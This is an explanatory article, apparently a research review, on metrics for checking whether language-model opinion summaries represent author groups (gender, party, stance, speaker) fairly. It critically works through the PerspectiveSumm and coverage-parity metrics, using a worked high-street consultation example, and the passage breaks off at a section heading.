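# Measuring fair representation of perspectives in language-model opinion summaries

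## What it means for a summary to represent its authors fairly

An opinion summary condenses texts by many people, such as product reviews, tweets or replies to a public consultation, into a few sentences. Someone who reads only the summary doesn't see the views it leaves out. Researchers who study fairness in opinion summaries ask whether the omitted views come evenly from everyone who wrote or mostly from some of them, such as women, supporters of one party, speakers of a dialect or opponents of a proposal. The source is the full set of texts being summarized. A group is all the authors, or all their texts, with the same value of a label such as gender, party or stance.

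Suppose a council asks residents whether it should close the high street to cars. Eight people send comments of equal length, six for the closure and two against, so supporters wrote 75% of the source and opponents 25%, whether one counts comments or words. The council officer wants a four-sentence summary. How many sentences should present the opponents' views, and how could anyone check that the summary includes that many?

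### Why a comparison with a reference does not help

Researchers usually grade a summary by comparing it with a reference, a human-written summary of the same source. ROUGE, the most popular metric of this kind, counts the words or word pairs that the two summaries share. BERTScore instead uses a model to turn the words into vectors, called embeddings, and counts vectors that lie close together as a match. Neither metric uses information about who wrote the source. If the writer of the council's reference left out the two opponents, a machine summary that also omits them will tend to score higher than one that includes them.

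In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give this as one of two reasons why such metrics miss unfairness, the other being that they were not designed to measure it. By their word-matching test, 95% of the human-written reference summaries of Amazon reviews under-represented at least one group of reviewers, against 68% of GPT-3.5's summaries of the same reviews. The groups were the five star ratings and each source held only eight reviews, so a short summary could easily under-represent one.

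Chhikara, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness for both Readers and Authors*, asked the people who wrote the source text to rate summaries of it. In three surveys, on Brexit, Covid vaccine mandates and campus hiring in India, 30 participants wrote a few sentences each and six others picked out reference summaries. The 30 authors then rated seven machine summaries from 1 to 10. In the vaccine survey, the program with the best ROUGE and BERTScore results ranked fifth in the authors' ratings, and the program they rated highest ranked last on ROUGE. Across all three surveys, the reference-based scores correlated negatively with the authors' ratings. The negative sign may not mean much, because each survey had only seven summaries and the average ratings in the vaccine survey ranged from 4.6 to 6.2. But the surveys offer no support for using reference-based scores as a substitute for authors'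 own judgments.

### Four choices behind every fairness metric

Fairness is easier to measure directly in an extractive summary than in an abstractive one. An extractive summary copies sentences or posts from the source, so each one still has a known author and anyone can count how many came from each group. An abstractive summary, the kind that language models normally write, rewords the content, so an evaluator has to infer whose views each statement came from. For example, "Residents worry about traffic" might condense an opponent's fear of jams on the side streets, a supporter's complaint about the high street as it is now, or both.

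Anyone who builds a metric then has to choose four things: a grouping, a target, a scorer and a tolerance. The grouping has to be chosen first. The council could group its comments by stance, but also by the writer's age or command of English, and a summary that is fair to both stances may still leave out everyone who writes poorly. The target is the share of the summary that each group ought to receive. The scorer links summary text to source texts. For an extractive summary, it can simply look up who wrote each copied sentence; for an abstractive one, it may use word overlap, an embedding model, a classifier or another language model, each with its own errors. The tolerance is how far a group may fall below its target before the summary counts as unfair.

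These choices can reverse the verdict on whether a summary is fair. Suppose the six supporters of the closure all say that the street would be safer, while one opponent writes about deliveries and the other about disabled access. The source has two groups if sorted by stance but three if sorted by argument, and two of those three belong to the opponents. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018) raise the same difficulty in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*. They take their groups as given and describe the choice of grouping as a normative matter that law or a platform's policy may have to decide.

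### Proportional and equal representation

Most of the literature uses one of two targets. Proportional representation requires each group's share of the summary to match its share of the source, so the officer's four sentences should split three to one. Equal representation requires every group to get the same share whatever its size, so they should split two and two.

The best argument for the proportional standard is that giving each side equal space can mislead the reader. An officer who reads two sentences for and two against will conclude that the town is evenly divided, when three in four of the people who wrote in were on one side. Zhang and colleagues use the proportional standard in their experiments because they hold that a summary should compress the source and keep its distribution of views. Dash and colleagues note that under this standard, a text's chance of entering the summary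 does not depend on which group wrote it. They also found a hint that people summarize this way unprompted. Their three annotators, who had no instructions about fairness, produced reference summaries that were closer to proportional machine summaries than to equal ones on all three of their datasets.

The case for equal representation is stronger when the shares in the source may not reflect public opinion. Eight replies are too few to measure it, and an organized campaign could have sent six of them. If the officer wants to know which arguments exist, a second sentence on disabled access is more useful than a third on road safety. Proportionality also works poorly for small groups in short summaries. In a four-sentence summary, a group with 5% of the source is entitled to a fifth of a sentence, which in practice means it gets no space. Dash and colleagues justify equal representation by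 merit, since groups whose texts are equally worth including have an equal claim to exposure. They also note that it fails when everyone in one group holds the same opinion and the members of an equally large group hold many, because the summary then repeats the first group's opinion and leaves out some of the second group's.

Dash and colleagues endorse neither standard, and that seems right. A summary needs proportional shares if it will be used to measure opinion, but probably not if it will be used as a list of considerations. No formula can determine which of the two the council asked for.

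### The first measurements, on tweets

*Fairness of Extractive Text Summarization*, a two-page paper by Shandilya, Ghosh and Ghosh (2018), introduced the problem to the research literature. Dash and colleagues followed with a longer study of three sets of tweets: 4,037 about the allergy drug Claritin (62% by women), 2,120 about the 2016 US presidential election (62% pro-Republican, 31% pro-Democratic, 7% neutral) and 488 about the MeToo movement (56% by women). Eight extractive programs, six traditional and two neural, each picked 50 tweets from each set.

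Before counting, the researchers checked whether one group wrote worse tweets than another. They compared the number of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs per tweet, and how much each tweet overlapped with the human references. The groups were nearly equal; on Claritin, for example, men averaged 8.19 such words and women 8.61. This check matters because it justifies giving every group the same chance of being represented. It would be less reassuring for people who write in dialect or misspell words, since their tweets could overlap less with a reference for that reason alone.

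Dash and colleagues used the four-fifths rule from US employment law to decide when a shortfall was serious. The rule is part of hiring guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in August 1978 (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, 1978). It compares the selection rates of race, sex or ethnic groups, where a group's rate is the fraction of its candidates that the employer selected. A rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as a sign of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). For summaries, the rule is applied to tweets instead of candidates. One program, LSA, chose 35 of the 2,505 tweets by women (1.40%) and 15 of the 1,532 by men (0.98%). The summary fails because the men's rate is 70% of the women's.

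The counts and ROUGE scores for Claritin below come from Dash and colleagues, and the ratios follow from the counts.

| Program | Tweets by women | Tweets by men | Group with the lower rate | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSDR | 31 | 19 | neither | 1.00 | 0.425 |
| SummaRuNNer-CNN | 30 | 20 | women | 0.92 | 0.409 |
| ClusterRank | 33 | 17 | men | 0.84 | 0.495 |
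| SummaRuNNer-RNN | 33 | 17 | men | 0.84 | 0.375 |
| LexRank | 34 | 16 | men | 0.77 | 0.393 |
| LUHN | 34 | 16 | men | 0.77 | 0.405 |
| SumBasic | 27 | 23 | women | 0.72 | 0.434 |
| LSA | 35 | 15 | men | 0.70 | 0.504 |

Of the eight programs, LSA had the best ROUGE score and the most lopsided selection. DSDR, whose selection matched the source almost exactly, scored well below LSA. Across the three datasets, 18 of the 24 summaries broke the four-fifths rule for at least one group. On the election tweets, one program left out all the neutral tweets, and the two neural programs each kept only one.

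ClusterRank passes with 17 tweets by men and LexRank fails with 16, a difference of one tweet in fifty. Chance alone moves the count by more than that. A random draw of 50 Claritin tweets would break the rule nearly half the time, which is about how often the programs did, with four failures in eight. The seven failures in eight on MeToo are harder to attribute to chance, but the tilt had no fixed direction, since five programs underrepresented women and two underrepresented men. One summary per program and dataset can show unfairness within that summary (summary-level unfairness), but not a consistent lean across many summaries (corpus-level unfairness).

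The rule can also reject a summary that represents both sides equally. In the high-street case, a summary that copies two comments from each side selects a third of the supporters' comments and all of the opponents', so it fails because the majority's selection rate is too low. Zhang and colleagues later used the 0.8 figure slightly differently, comparing each group's share of the summary with 0.8 times its share of the source. The employment rule instead compares each group's selection rate with 0.8 times the highest group's rate. LexRank's selection of 16 tweets by men fails the employment rule but would pass Zhang and colleagues' test.

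Dash and colleagues also built programs that meet a chosen target. The main one, FairSumm, looks for the 50 tweets that best cover the source without repeating each other, under a fixed quota for each group. FairSumm had higher ROUGE scores with the quotas than without them on every dataset.

### What readers perceive as fair

The work above treats fairness as something owed to authors. In *Fairness for Whom?*, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) asked whether readers notice when a summary is unfair. They took 50 election tweets (17 pro-Republican, 17 pro-Democratic, 16 neutral) and 50 MeToo tweets (half by men, half by women), and used FairSumm to produce 21 summaries with graded amounts of bias, each containing 15 tweets. One election series kept three neutral tweets throughout and went from twelve pro-Democratic and no pro-Republican tweets to the reverse, in steps of two. Six annotators,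 three men and three women aged 18 to 30, first listed every distinct opinion in the source tweets. They then rated each summary on a four-step scale from very fair to very unfair and explained their rating. They saw only the text of the tweets, not who wrote them.

On the election tweets, the annotators' fairness labels followed the balance of the parties. Most called the lopsided summaries very unfair and the even ones very fair, and they cited both the political groups and the opinions as reasons. On the MeToo tweets, the labels were unrelated to the balance of men and women, and the annotators mostly cited the representation of opinions. Readers can tell which side a tweet attacking Clinton comes from, but they may not be able to tell whether a man or a woman wrote a tweet about harassment, and they can't object to a group's absence if the text doesn't let them identify the group.

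ROUGE correlated loosely with these judgements, at between 0.51 and 0.64 with the fraction of annotators who called a summary very fair, even though the researchers had balanced the reference summaries. For the election tweets, they did this by recruiting 15 left-leaning and 15 right-leaning workers to make the references. A summary with twelve pro-Republican tweets and no pro-Democratic ones got about the same ROUGE score as one with six of each.

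Shandilya and colleagues instead propose a measure called Perceived Opinion Bias. Each annotator marks each listed opinion as fully present in the summary (1), somewhat adequately represented (0.5), inadequately represented (−0.5) or absent (−1). The measure averages each opinion's marks across annotators, then uses the Gini coefficient, a standard index of income inequality, to calculate how unevenly the opinions were represented. Its scores correlated at 0.74 to 0.94 with the fraction of annotators who called a summary very unfair, which is much better than ROUGE. However, the same six people supplied both the marks and the fairness judgments, and each correlation covered six to eight summaries. The Gini coefficient is also unreliable here because it divides by the average score, which can be zero or negative when a summary omits most opinions.

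The study cannot show whether readers prefer proportional or equal representation. The groups were equal or nearly equal in size in both sets of tweets, so a summary that met one target would also meet the other. The researchers also chose well-formed, informative tweets, so none of the six annotators had to judge how a summary treated poorly written ones.

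## PerspectiveSumm: comparing each group's share of the source with its share of the summary

A language model rewords its source, so an evaluator first has to estimate how much of the summary came from each group. Zhang and colleagues compare the summary with each group's texts separately and turn the results into shares of the summary. They then compare these with each group's share of the source, following the proportional standard.

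Zhang and colleagues presented the method in June 2024 at NAACL, a large conference on language processing, along with a benchmark called PerspectiveSumm and results for nine language models.

### Six datasets and their groups

PerspectiveSumm combines six existing datasets.

| Dataset | What one source contains | Groups | Number of groups | Number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin | Tweets about the allergy drug | Gender | 2 | 1,350 |
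| US Election | Tweets about the 2016 election | Party leaning | 3 | 1,350 |
| Yelp | Eight reviews of a business | Sentiment | 3 | 1,500 |
| Amazon | Eight reviews of a product | Star rating | 5 | 1,500 |
| Supreme Court | Part of an oral argument | Speaker | 3–10 | 665 |
| Intelligence Squared (IQ2) | Part of a public debate | Speaker | 2–10 | 1,421 |

The tweets come from the earlier work on extractive summaries. The data company Figure Eight released the Claritin tweets with gender labels. For the election tweets, Dash and colleagues sorted existing labels into three classes: tweets that support Trump or attack Clinton are pro-Republican, tweets that support Clinton or attack Trump are pro-Democratic, and tweets that attack both candidates or neither are neutral. Zhang and colleagues summarized small sets drawn from the thousands of tweets, each with a chosen mix, such as two tweets by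 men and eight by women. They repeated this with other mixes and sizes. They acknowledge that sources built this way may not resemble what people post.

Yelp's reviews came without sentiment labels, so the researchers used a classifier from the software toolkit NLTK, and any mistakes it makes carry over into the source shares. On Amazon, the star ratings are the reviewers' own, but a source's eight reviews rarely cover all five ratings evenly. In the sample record that Zhang and colleagues published with their code, one reviewer gave a brand of snack bags three stars and all the others gave it five, so the source contains only two of the five possible groups.

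In the transcripts, each speaker counts as a group, so a group's "perspective" can consist of remarks that express no opinion. One Supreme Court source opens with Justice Stevens announcing the case and calling on the first lawyer. If he says nothing else in that part of the hearing, the announcement is his group's entire perspective, and a summary that leaves it out could count as unfair to him.

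### Estimating each group's share of the summary

A group's share of the source is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it wrote divided by the number of tokens in the source. This gives more weight to people who write at length. If one of the two opponents of the high-street closure had sent 400 words and everyone else 100 each, the opponents would be 25% of the people but would have written 45% of the source, and nearly half of a fair summary would have to cover their views.

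Zhang and colleagues use three scorers to estimate each group's share of the summary. The simplest, N-gramScore, matches single words. A word in the summary counts for every group whose texts contain it, and the researchers then convert the counts into shares that add up to 100%. They also tried matching pairs and triples of words, but in over 80% of cases the summary and the source had none in common.

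Words that both sides use pull the estimate towards an equal split. Suppose a 40-word summary of the consultation contains 30 words that both sides used, such as "the", "street" and "cars", eight that only supporters used and two that only opponents used. The supporters get 38 matches and the opponents 32, or 54% and 46%. The supporters' estimated share is far below the 75% they are due, even though the distinctive words favour them by four to one, so they would be scored as under-represented. Zhang and colleagues do not describe a step that removes common words.

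They noticed this effect when they checked the scorers on 100 Claritin sources. They replaced each summary with five tweets, either all by men or with men and women in the same proportions as in the source. All three scorers rated the all-male selections as clearly less fair, but word matching penalized them least because many of the men's words also occurred in the women's tweets. Separating an all-male selection from a proportional one is an easy test, and passing it doesn't show that a scorer can tell a 75% share from a 60% share.

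The scorer's pull towards equal shares could also explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced fewer fair summaries on Claritin when the source wasn't split evenly between men and women. The models may handle uneven sources badly, but a scorer that returned 50/50 for every summary would produce the same pattern. With the paper's tolerance of 0.8, it would mark a summary unfair whenever one gender wrote more than 62.5% of the source text.

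The other two scorers use neural models to allow for rewording. BERTScore, which researchers normally use to compare a summary with a reference, here compares the summary with everything that one group wrote. BARTScore uses BART, a language model that reads one text and generates another. It is the average log-probability per token that BART assigns to the summary, given the group's texts. Higher scores, which are closer to zero, mean that the summary is easier to predict from those texts. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a measure of entailment, or whether the group's texts imply the summary. Both neural scorers have a limit on input length, so only word matching works on full transcripts. However, word matching on informal text misses misspelled words that the summary corrects.

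BERTScore and BARTScore give one number per group, and those numbers don't add up to 100%. Zhang and colleagues convert them into shares with the softmax function:

share of group k = exp(s_k / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Here s_k is the score of group k, the sum runs over all groups, and T is a constant called the temperature. A lower temperature turns the same difference in scores into a larger difference in shares. At the paper's temperature of 0.1, supporters get 75% of the summary if their score is 0.11 higher than the opponents'. At a temperature of 1, they would get 53%.

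The result measures how much more similar the summary is to one group's texts than to another's, not each group's share of the summary. Suppose supporters wrote 90% of the source in a larger consultation. If the summary is equally similar to both sides' texts, the softmax returns 50/50, and the metric counts the majority as underrepresented by 40 percentage points. That is correct under the proportional standard if the summary gave both sides the same space, but the summary might instead have described in general terms a dispute that both sides wrote about. Similarity also need not grow with the size of a group. If more supporters send in the same argument, their share of the source rises, but the summary's similarity to their texts barely changes.

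A single temperature also can't suit both neural scorers. BERTScore averages similarities between word vectors, and its values for texts on the same topic tend to lie close together. If two groups' scores differ by 0.01, the softmax with a temperature of 0.1 gives them 52.5% and 47.5% of the summary. BARTScore averages log-probabilities, which can differ by much more. At the same temperature, a difference of 0.5 gives the lower-scoring group less than 1%.

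### Four scores computed from the shares

Zhang and colleagues compute four scores from each group's share of the source, p_k, and its share of the summary, q_k, where k is the group and r is the number of groups. Suppose supporters and opponents have shares of 0.75 and 0.25 in the high-street comments, and estimated shares of 0.85 and 0.15 in a summary of them.

**Binary Unfair Rate (BUR)** is 1 if q_k < τ · p_k for at least one group, and 0 otherwise. The tolerance τ is 0.8 in the main experiments. Supporters need at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 of the summary and have 0.85, so they meet their threshold. Opponents need at least 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 but have only 0.15, so BUR is 1. Averaging BUR over a dataset gives the percentage of unfair summaries.

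**Unfair Error Rate (UER)** is the average shortfall, (1/r) Σ_k max(0, p_k − q_k). Supporters have no shortfall and opponents are short by 0.10, so UER is 0.10 / 2 = 0.05.

**Area Under Curve (AUC)** averages BUR over all tolerances from 0 to 1, so users don't have to choose one. The opponents' share of the summary is 0.15 / 0.25 = 60% of their share of the source. The summary passes at tolerances up to 0.6 and fails above that, so its AUC is 0.4. For a single summary, AUC is the fraction by which the worst-off group falls short of its source share.

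**Second-Order Fairness (SOF)** measures how unevenly the shortfalls are spread across groups. It is the average absolute difference between each group's shortfall and the average shortfall. The shortfalls here are 0 and 0.10, so their average is 0.05. Each differs from that average by 0.05, so SOF is 0.05.

With two groups, SOF for one summary always equals UER, because only one group can fall short at a time. SOF adds information when it is computed from each group's average shortfall over the whole dataset, as Zhang and colleagues specify in a footnote to the first version of the paper. If half the summaries underrepresent men and the other half underrepresent women by the same amount, the dataset's UER is high and its SOF is zero. SOF is therefore the only one of the four metrics that measures fairness across the whole dataset.

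The other scores can give very different results for the same summary. If one of two groups wrote 5% of the source and the summary omits it, UER is only 0.025, while AUC is 1. If the two groups wrote equal amounts and the summary splits 60/40, UER is 0.05, AUC is 0.2 and the summary just passes BUR. Ranking by UER would therefore favor the summary that omits a group.

UER also shrinks as groups are added, because the formula divides by the number of groups. Its maximum is 50% with two groups, 20% with five and 10% with ten. Multiplying UER by the number of groups gives the share of the summary that went to the wrong group. For GPT-4, this share was higher on Amazon (about 27%) than on Claritin (about 20%), even though its average UER was lower on Amazon (5.49%) than on Claritin (9.94%).

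BUR, by contrast, tends to rise with the number of groups, because a summary fails if even one group is below its threshold. If every group independently had a 20% chance of falling short, 36% of summaries with two groups would be unfair, 67% with five and 89% with ten. Groups aren't independent, since a larger share for one leaves less for the others, but the tendency remains. Small groups add to it. A speaker with 2% of a transcript needs at least 1.6% of the summary, which is one or two words in a summary of a hundred.

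The tolerance of 0.8, borrowed from the four-fifths rule for hiring, is also hard to justify as a general standard. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticize researchers in responsible AI for treating that rule as the whole of US disparate impact law when it is only one part. Zhang and colleagues say that the right tolerance depends on the application, and should be stricter for the political views of two parties than for product reviews, but they use 0.8 for both. They also suggest a tolerance of 0 for users who only want every group to appear in the summary. At 0, however, only a negative share would fail the test, so every summary passes, even one that omits a group. Checking that every group appears would require a very small positive tolerance.

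### Results for models from 2023

The nine models were text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from OpenAI, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, Alpaca (a fine-tuned version of the first Llama), Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude Instant. All are several generations old, so the results are more useful for understanding the metrics than for judging today's systems. The researchers gave the models a short prompt that asked for a summary without mentioning fairness. GPT-4's BUR, in percent, was as follows:

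| Dataset | Groups | Word matching | BERTScore | BARTScore | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin | 2 | 50.8 | 70.4 | 77.9 | 66.4 |
| US Election | 3 | 65.8 | 78.8 | 95.2 | 79.9 |
| Yelp | 3 | 20.3 | 36.6 | 61.4 | 39.4 |
| Amazon | 5 | 59.9 | 72.0 | 92.5 | 74.8 |
| IQ2 | 2–10 | 79.5 | 88.9 | 94.8 | 87.7 |
| Supreme Court | 3–10 | 95.3 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |

Zhang and colleagues take the Amazon average to mean that around three in four summaries of product reviews are biased towards one side. But the measured rate depends heavily on the scorer. On Yelp, GPT-4 is unfair in a fifth of its summaries by word matching and in three-fifths by BARTScore. The choice of model matters much less. The average BUR ranges from 36% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 46% for PaLM 2 on Yelp, and from 62% to 68% on Claritin. The researchers conclude that the Llama 2 models did best overall and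 that there was no strong evidence that GPT-4 is fairer than GPT-3.5 Turbo. I would put little weight on the ranking, because the scorers disagree so much and only the weakest models stand out from the rest.

BUR can be very high when a source has many groups. On the Supreme Court excerpts, seven of the eight models tested had an average BUR between 96% and 98%. When nearly every summary is rated unfair, BUR can't distinguish careful summaries from careless ones. Other factors also matter, since Yelp has more groups than Claritin but a much lower BUR, possibly because some Yelp sources contain almost nothing but positive reviews, which leaves few groups to neglect.

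Claude Instant could read 100,000 tokens, so the researchers gave it whole transcripts instead of excerpts. Scored by word matching, its BUR was 99% on the Supreme Court and 100% on IQ2, and they infer that long inputs make fairness harder. But a whole transcript probably has more speakers than an excerpt, which would raise BUR by itself. Claude Instant's UER was 1.8% and 2.4%, lower than any other model's by the same scorer, as one would expect if the formula divided by more speakers. Only Claude Instant summarized whole transcripts, and it didn't summarize the excerpts, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length, number of speakers and model.

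### Human-written summaries

Human-written reference summaries did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo's on both Yelp and Amazon when measured by word matching or BERTScore. By word matching, 68% of the human summaries of Yelp reviews failed, compared with 21% of the model's. By BARTScore, the human summaries did better, with 56% failing compared with 64% of the model's.

The metrics did catch some real omissions. One human summary recommends a Mexican restaurant for its margaritas and calls the food average. It doesn't mention that one reviewer was served pink beef on one visit, or that the reviewer and a friend fell ill after another visit.

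Several of the reference results look wrong, however. On Amazon, word matching and BERTScore give identical figures, a BUR of 95.00% and a UER of 18.50%, which is unlikely for two such different scorers. On Yelp, the word-matching UER is 26.43%. With three groups, an unfair summary can have a UER of at most 33.3% and a fair one at most 6.7%, so a dataset with 68% unfair summaries can't average more than 24.8%. The reported figure is possible only if the calculation differed from the published formula, perhaps by dividing by fewer groups. The paper's example of an unfair Amazon reference is also wrong. It is supposed to be about a tank top, but the printed text is a machine-written summary of Claritin tweets. That may only be a mistake in preparing the appendix, but the reference scores need to be recalculated to check the claim that people summarize less fairly than GPT-3.5.

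### Attempts to make summaries fairer

The researchers tested changes to GPT-3.5 Turbo's Claritin summaries and scored the results by word matching. BUR fell when they raised the model's sampling temperature, which makes its choice of words more random and is separate from the softmax temperature in the metric. Summaries of three sentences were fairer than summaries of one or five. Both changes involve a trade-off with quality. In a human evaluation of 20 summaries, average coherence fell from 4.3 to 3.7 out of 5 when the sampling temperature rose from 0 to 1.

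The third change added a definition of fairness to the prompt. The new text gave the percentages of reviews written by men and women, with an instruction to keep the same percentages in the summary. BUR on Claritin fell from 51.11% to 47.48%, or from 690 unfair summaries to 641. On the election tweets it fell from 72.67% to 67.04%, but on Yelp the difference was one summary. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 improved slightly on Claritin and got worse on the other two datasets, with BUR on the election tweets rising from 60% to 68%.

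It isn't clear how the model could have followed the instruction. The prompt gave the overall percentages but didn't mark which tweets came from men, and the tweets were in random order. The model could only infer each writer's gender from the text.

One example that the paper presents as a success shows that the score may have little to do with anyone's perspective. The source has two tweets by men, a pharmacy check-in and a joke about a girl who says she is sick, and eight by women, one of whom still feels terrible after two Claritin and five aspirins. Without the instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote that the reviews were mixed and that some people mentioned negative side effects. With it, the model wrote that Claritin works well for many people and relieves allergy symptoms. By this metric, the first summary is unfair and the second is fair, although the second mentions no dissatisfaction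 and nothing in either one distinguishes the men from the women.

The fairness instruction also seemed to raise SOF on Claritin from 0.17 to 0.98, which the researchers read as a new bias towards one gender. With a UER of 7.18%, an SOF of 0.98 means average shortfalls of about 8.2% for one gender and 6.2% for the other. But the first version of the paper gives the rates as 7.28% for men and 7.08% for women. These also average 7.18%, but by the formula they give an SOF of 0.10, lower than before the instruction was added. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference, and the later version drops the two rates, so the rise remains unconfirmed.

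### Comparison with human judgments

To find out whether people agreed with the metrics, Zhang and colleagues had four annotators examine summaries that four of the models wrote of 20 Claritin, 20 Yelp and 10 IQ2 sources. The annotators split each summary into its smallest factual claims. "People joke about Claritin and find it effective", for example, contains two. For each claim, they marked which groups' texts supported it, and the researchers computed BUR and UER from the counts. In a pilot, the annotators' agreement on this task was 0.69 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

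The annotators then rated how well the summary represented each group, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only a 5, which meant the group got more than 80% of its due share, counted as fair. Agreement was lower on these ratings, with a kappa of 0.41. The researchers call this high, but many statisticians would call it moderate.

The table gives the percentage of unfair summaries by each method. The automatic figures are averages over the three scorers and cover the full datasets.

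| Model | Claritin, claims | Claritin, ratings | Claritin, automatic | Yelp, claims | Yelp, ratings | Yelp, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 76.5 | 85.0 | 65.4 | 45.0 | 88.2 | 44.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 58.8 | 51.8 | 62.9 | 15.0 | 64.7 | 43.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.4 | 45.0 | 64.3 | 42.1 | 62.5 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4 | 76.2 | 80.0 | 66.4 | 40.0 | 88.2 | 39.4 |

By the count of claims, text-davinci-003 was the fairest model on Claritin, Yelp and IQ2. The automatic metrics agree on Claritin but rank it third of four on Yelp and second on IQ2. The annotators' ratings favour GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers present as agreement with the automatic metrics. Yet on Claritin, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the best rating but was the least fair by the count of claims, although both measures came from the same annotators. On IQ2, the ratings could not distinguish the models because the annotators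 rated every summary unfair.

Small samples explain part of the disagreement. On Yelp, 15.0% is three unfair summaries out of 20, and 42.1% is eight out of 19. But if 20 summaries are too few to rank the models, they can't validate a metric that ranks them either.

The strongest evidence for the metrics is a correlation of 0.91 between the group shares that BARTScore estimated and the shares that the annotators' claims implied. The correlation was measured only on GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries on Claritin. Zhang and colleagues also used these summaries to choose the softmax temperature. They tried a range of temperatures and picked 0.1 because agreement with the annotators was high there. A fair test would have chosen the temperature using some summaries and measured the correlation on others.

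Even with a true correlation of 0.91, BUR could give many wrong verdicts, because it turns each share into a pass or a fail. If the opponents of the closure need 20% of the summary, it fails with an estimate of 19% and passes with 21%. The paper reports no such correlation for word matching or BERTScore, or for BARTScore on any other dataset. The annotators labelled no Supreme Court summaries, so the paper has no human check on the dataset where the metrics fail almost every summary.

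## Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity: counting how many authors each summary sentence covers

PerspectiveSumm's metrics measure the share of a summary that each group gets. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024, revised March 2025) counts authors instead, by estimating how many of each group's texts support each statement in the summary. Yusen Zhang, a co-author, was also the first author of PerspectiveSumm. The paper makes two objections to metrics based on shares.

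Share-based metrics don't account for repetition in the source. In the high-street example where all six supporters write about safety and the two opponents about deliveries and disabled access, a summary with one sentence for each argument leaves nobody out. But the supporters wrote 75% of the source and get a third of the summary, so it fails BUR, PerspectiveSumm's pass-or-fail test. To pass with three sentences, the officer would have to mention safety twice and drop one of the opponents' points. Share-based metrics also don't account for words like "most". "Most residents think the street would be safer" can represent six comments but is hardly longer than a sentence about one.

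The second objection is that averaging scores over single summaries can hide a consistent bias towards one side. A program that always favours the opponents can have the same average score as one that favours each side half the time. PerspectiveSumm's SOF can detect such a bias, but it is based on shares, so the first objection still applies.

### From claims to covered comments

GPT-3.5 first splits each sentence of the summary into simple claims that each state one fact, and removes phrases such as "the articles say". If two claims imply each other with a probability above 0.95, the procedure keeps only one, so a repeated argument counts once.

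An entailment model then takes each source text together with each claim and estimates the probability that the text implies the claim. It reads long texts in chunks of up to 100 words, and the chunk with the highest probability counts. Averaging these probabilities over a group's texts and all the claims gives the group's coverage:

c_k = (1 / (n_k · m)) Σ_i Σ_j p_ij

Here n_k is the number of texts in group k, m is the number of claims, and p_ij is the probability that text i entails claim j. The overall coverage, c, is the same average over every text in the source. Equal Coverage is the average distance between the two:

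EC = (1/r) Σ_k |c − c_k|

where r is the number of groups. A score of 0 means that every group has the same coverage, and higher scores are less fair.

This can differ from a comparison of shares. For example, suppose the supporters give more varied reasons and the summary makes three claims. For simplicity, assume each comment either entails a claim or doesn't.

| Claim | Supporters whose comments entail it (of 6) | Opponents whose comments entail it (of 2) |
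|---|---|---|
| The street would be safer | 4 | 0 |
| Cafés could put tables outside | 2 | 0 |
| Deliveries would be harder | 0 | 1 |

The supporters' coverage is 6 matches out of a possible 18, or 0.333. The opponents' is 1 out of 6, or 0.167, and the overall coverage is 7 out of 24, or 0.292. The supporters are 0.042 above the overall figure and the opponents 0.125 below it, so EC is 0.083. The same summary is acceptable by share of claims, since the supporters have two-thirds and need 60% at the usual tolerance of 0.8, while the opponents have one-third and need 20%. The summary leaves out the opponent who wrote about disabled access, and this omission affects EC but doesn't show up in the shares.

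With two groups, EC is half the difference between their coverages, whatever their sizes. EC has no built-in threshold, so a score of 0.083 doesn't by itself count as unfair. Li and colleagues estimate the range of possible scores on each dataset by picking source sentences one at a time to make EC as low or as high as they can. On Amazon reviews, the estimated range is 0.017 to 0.251.

### Between proportional and equal representation

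Equal Coverage gives every author the same chance of being covered. How much of the summary each side needs depends on how much people repeat each other. If every comment makes a different point, each claim covers one author, so six supporters need three times as many claims as two opponents, which is proportional representation. If everyone on each side makes the same point, one claim covers a whole side, so both sides need the same number of claims, which is equal representation. Real sources fall between these two cases.

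This answers Dash and colleagues' objection that equal representation repeats the opinion of a unanimous group and leaves out some opinions of a divided one. But the summary can again mislead the reader. In the first example above, the summary has one sentence each on safety, deliveries and disabled access. Its EC is a perfect 0, yet a reader would find two arguments against the closure and one in favour. The word "most" would correct that impression, and Li and colleagues rely on such words when they argue against shares.

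Their metric doesn't check whether those words are accurate. "Most residents want a safer street" and "A few residents want a safer street" should give the council very different information. But an entailment model compares each claim with one comment at a time, and no single comment can show what most residents think. A strict model would give both versions a low probability, and a lenient one would match both with the same comments. The prompt that Li and colleagues publish for splitting news summaries doesn't mention quantifiers, so words like "most" may well remain in the claims.

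### Coverage Parity

Coverage Parity, or CP, applies the same idea to many summaries. For each source text, Li and colleagues calculate how far its coverage lies above or below the overall coverage for its source. They collect these differences from every source in the dataset, average them within each group, and only then drop the signs:

CP = (1/r) Σ_k |average of (c_i − c) over all texts in group k|

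where c_i is the coverage of one text and c is the overall coverage for its source. In the worked example, the average difference is +0.042 for supporters and −0.125 for opponents. Suppose the officer summarizes a second consultation of the same size and the result tilts by the same amounts towards the opponents. The differences cancel, and CP is 0. If the second summary tilts towards the supporters again, CP is 0.083. The average EC is 0.083 in both cases. The signs of the group averages also show which group a model tends to favour.

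### Agreement with annotators

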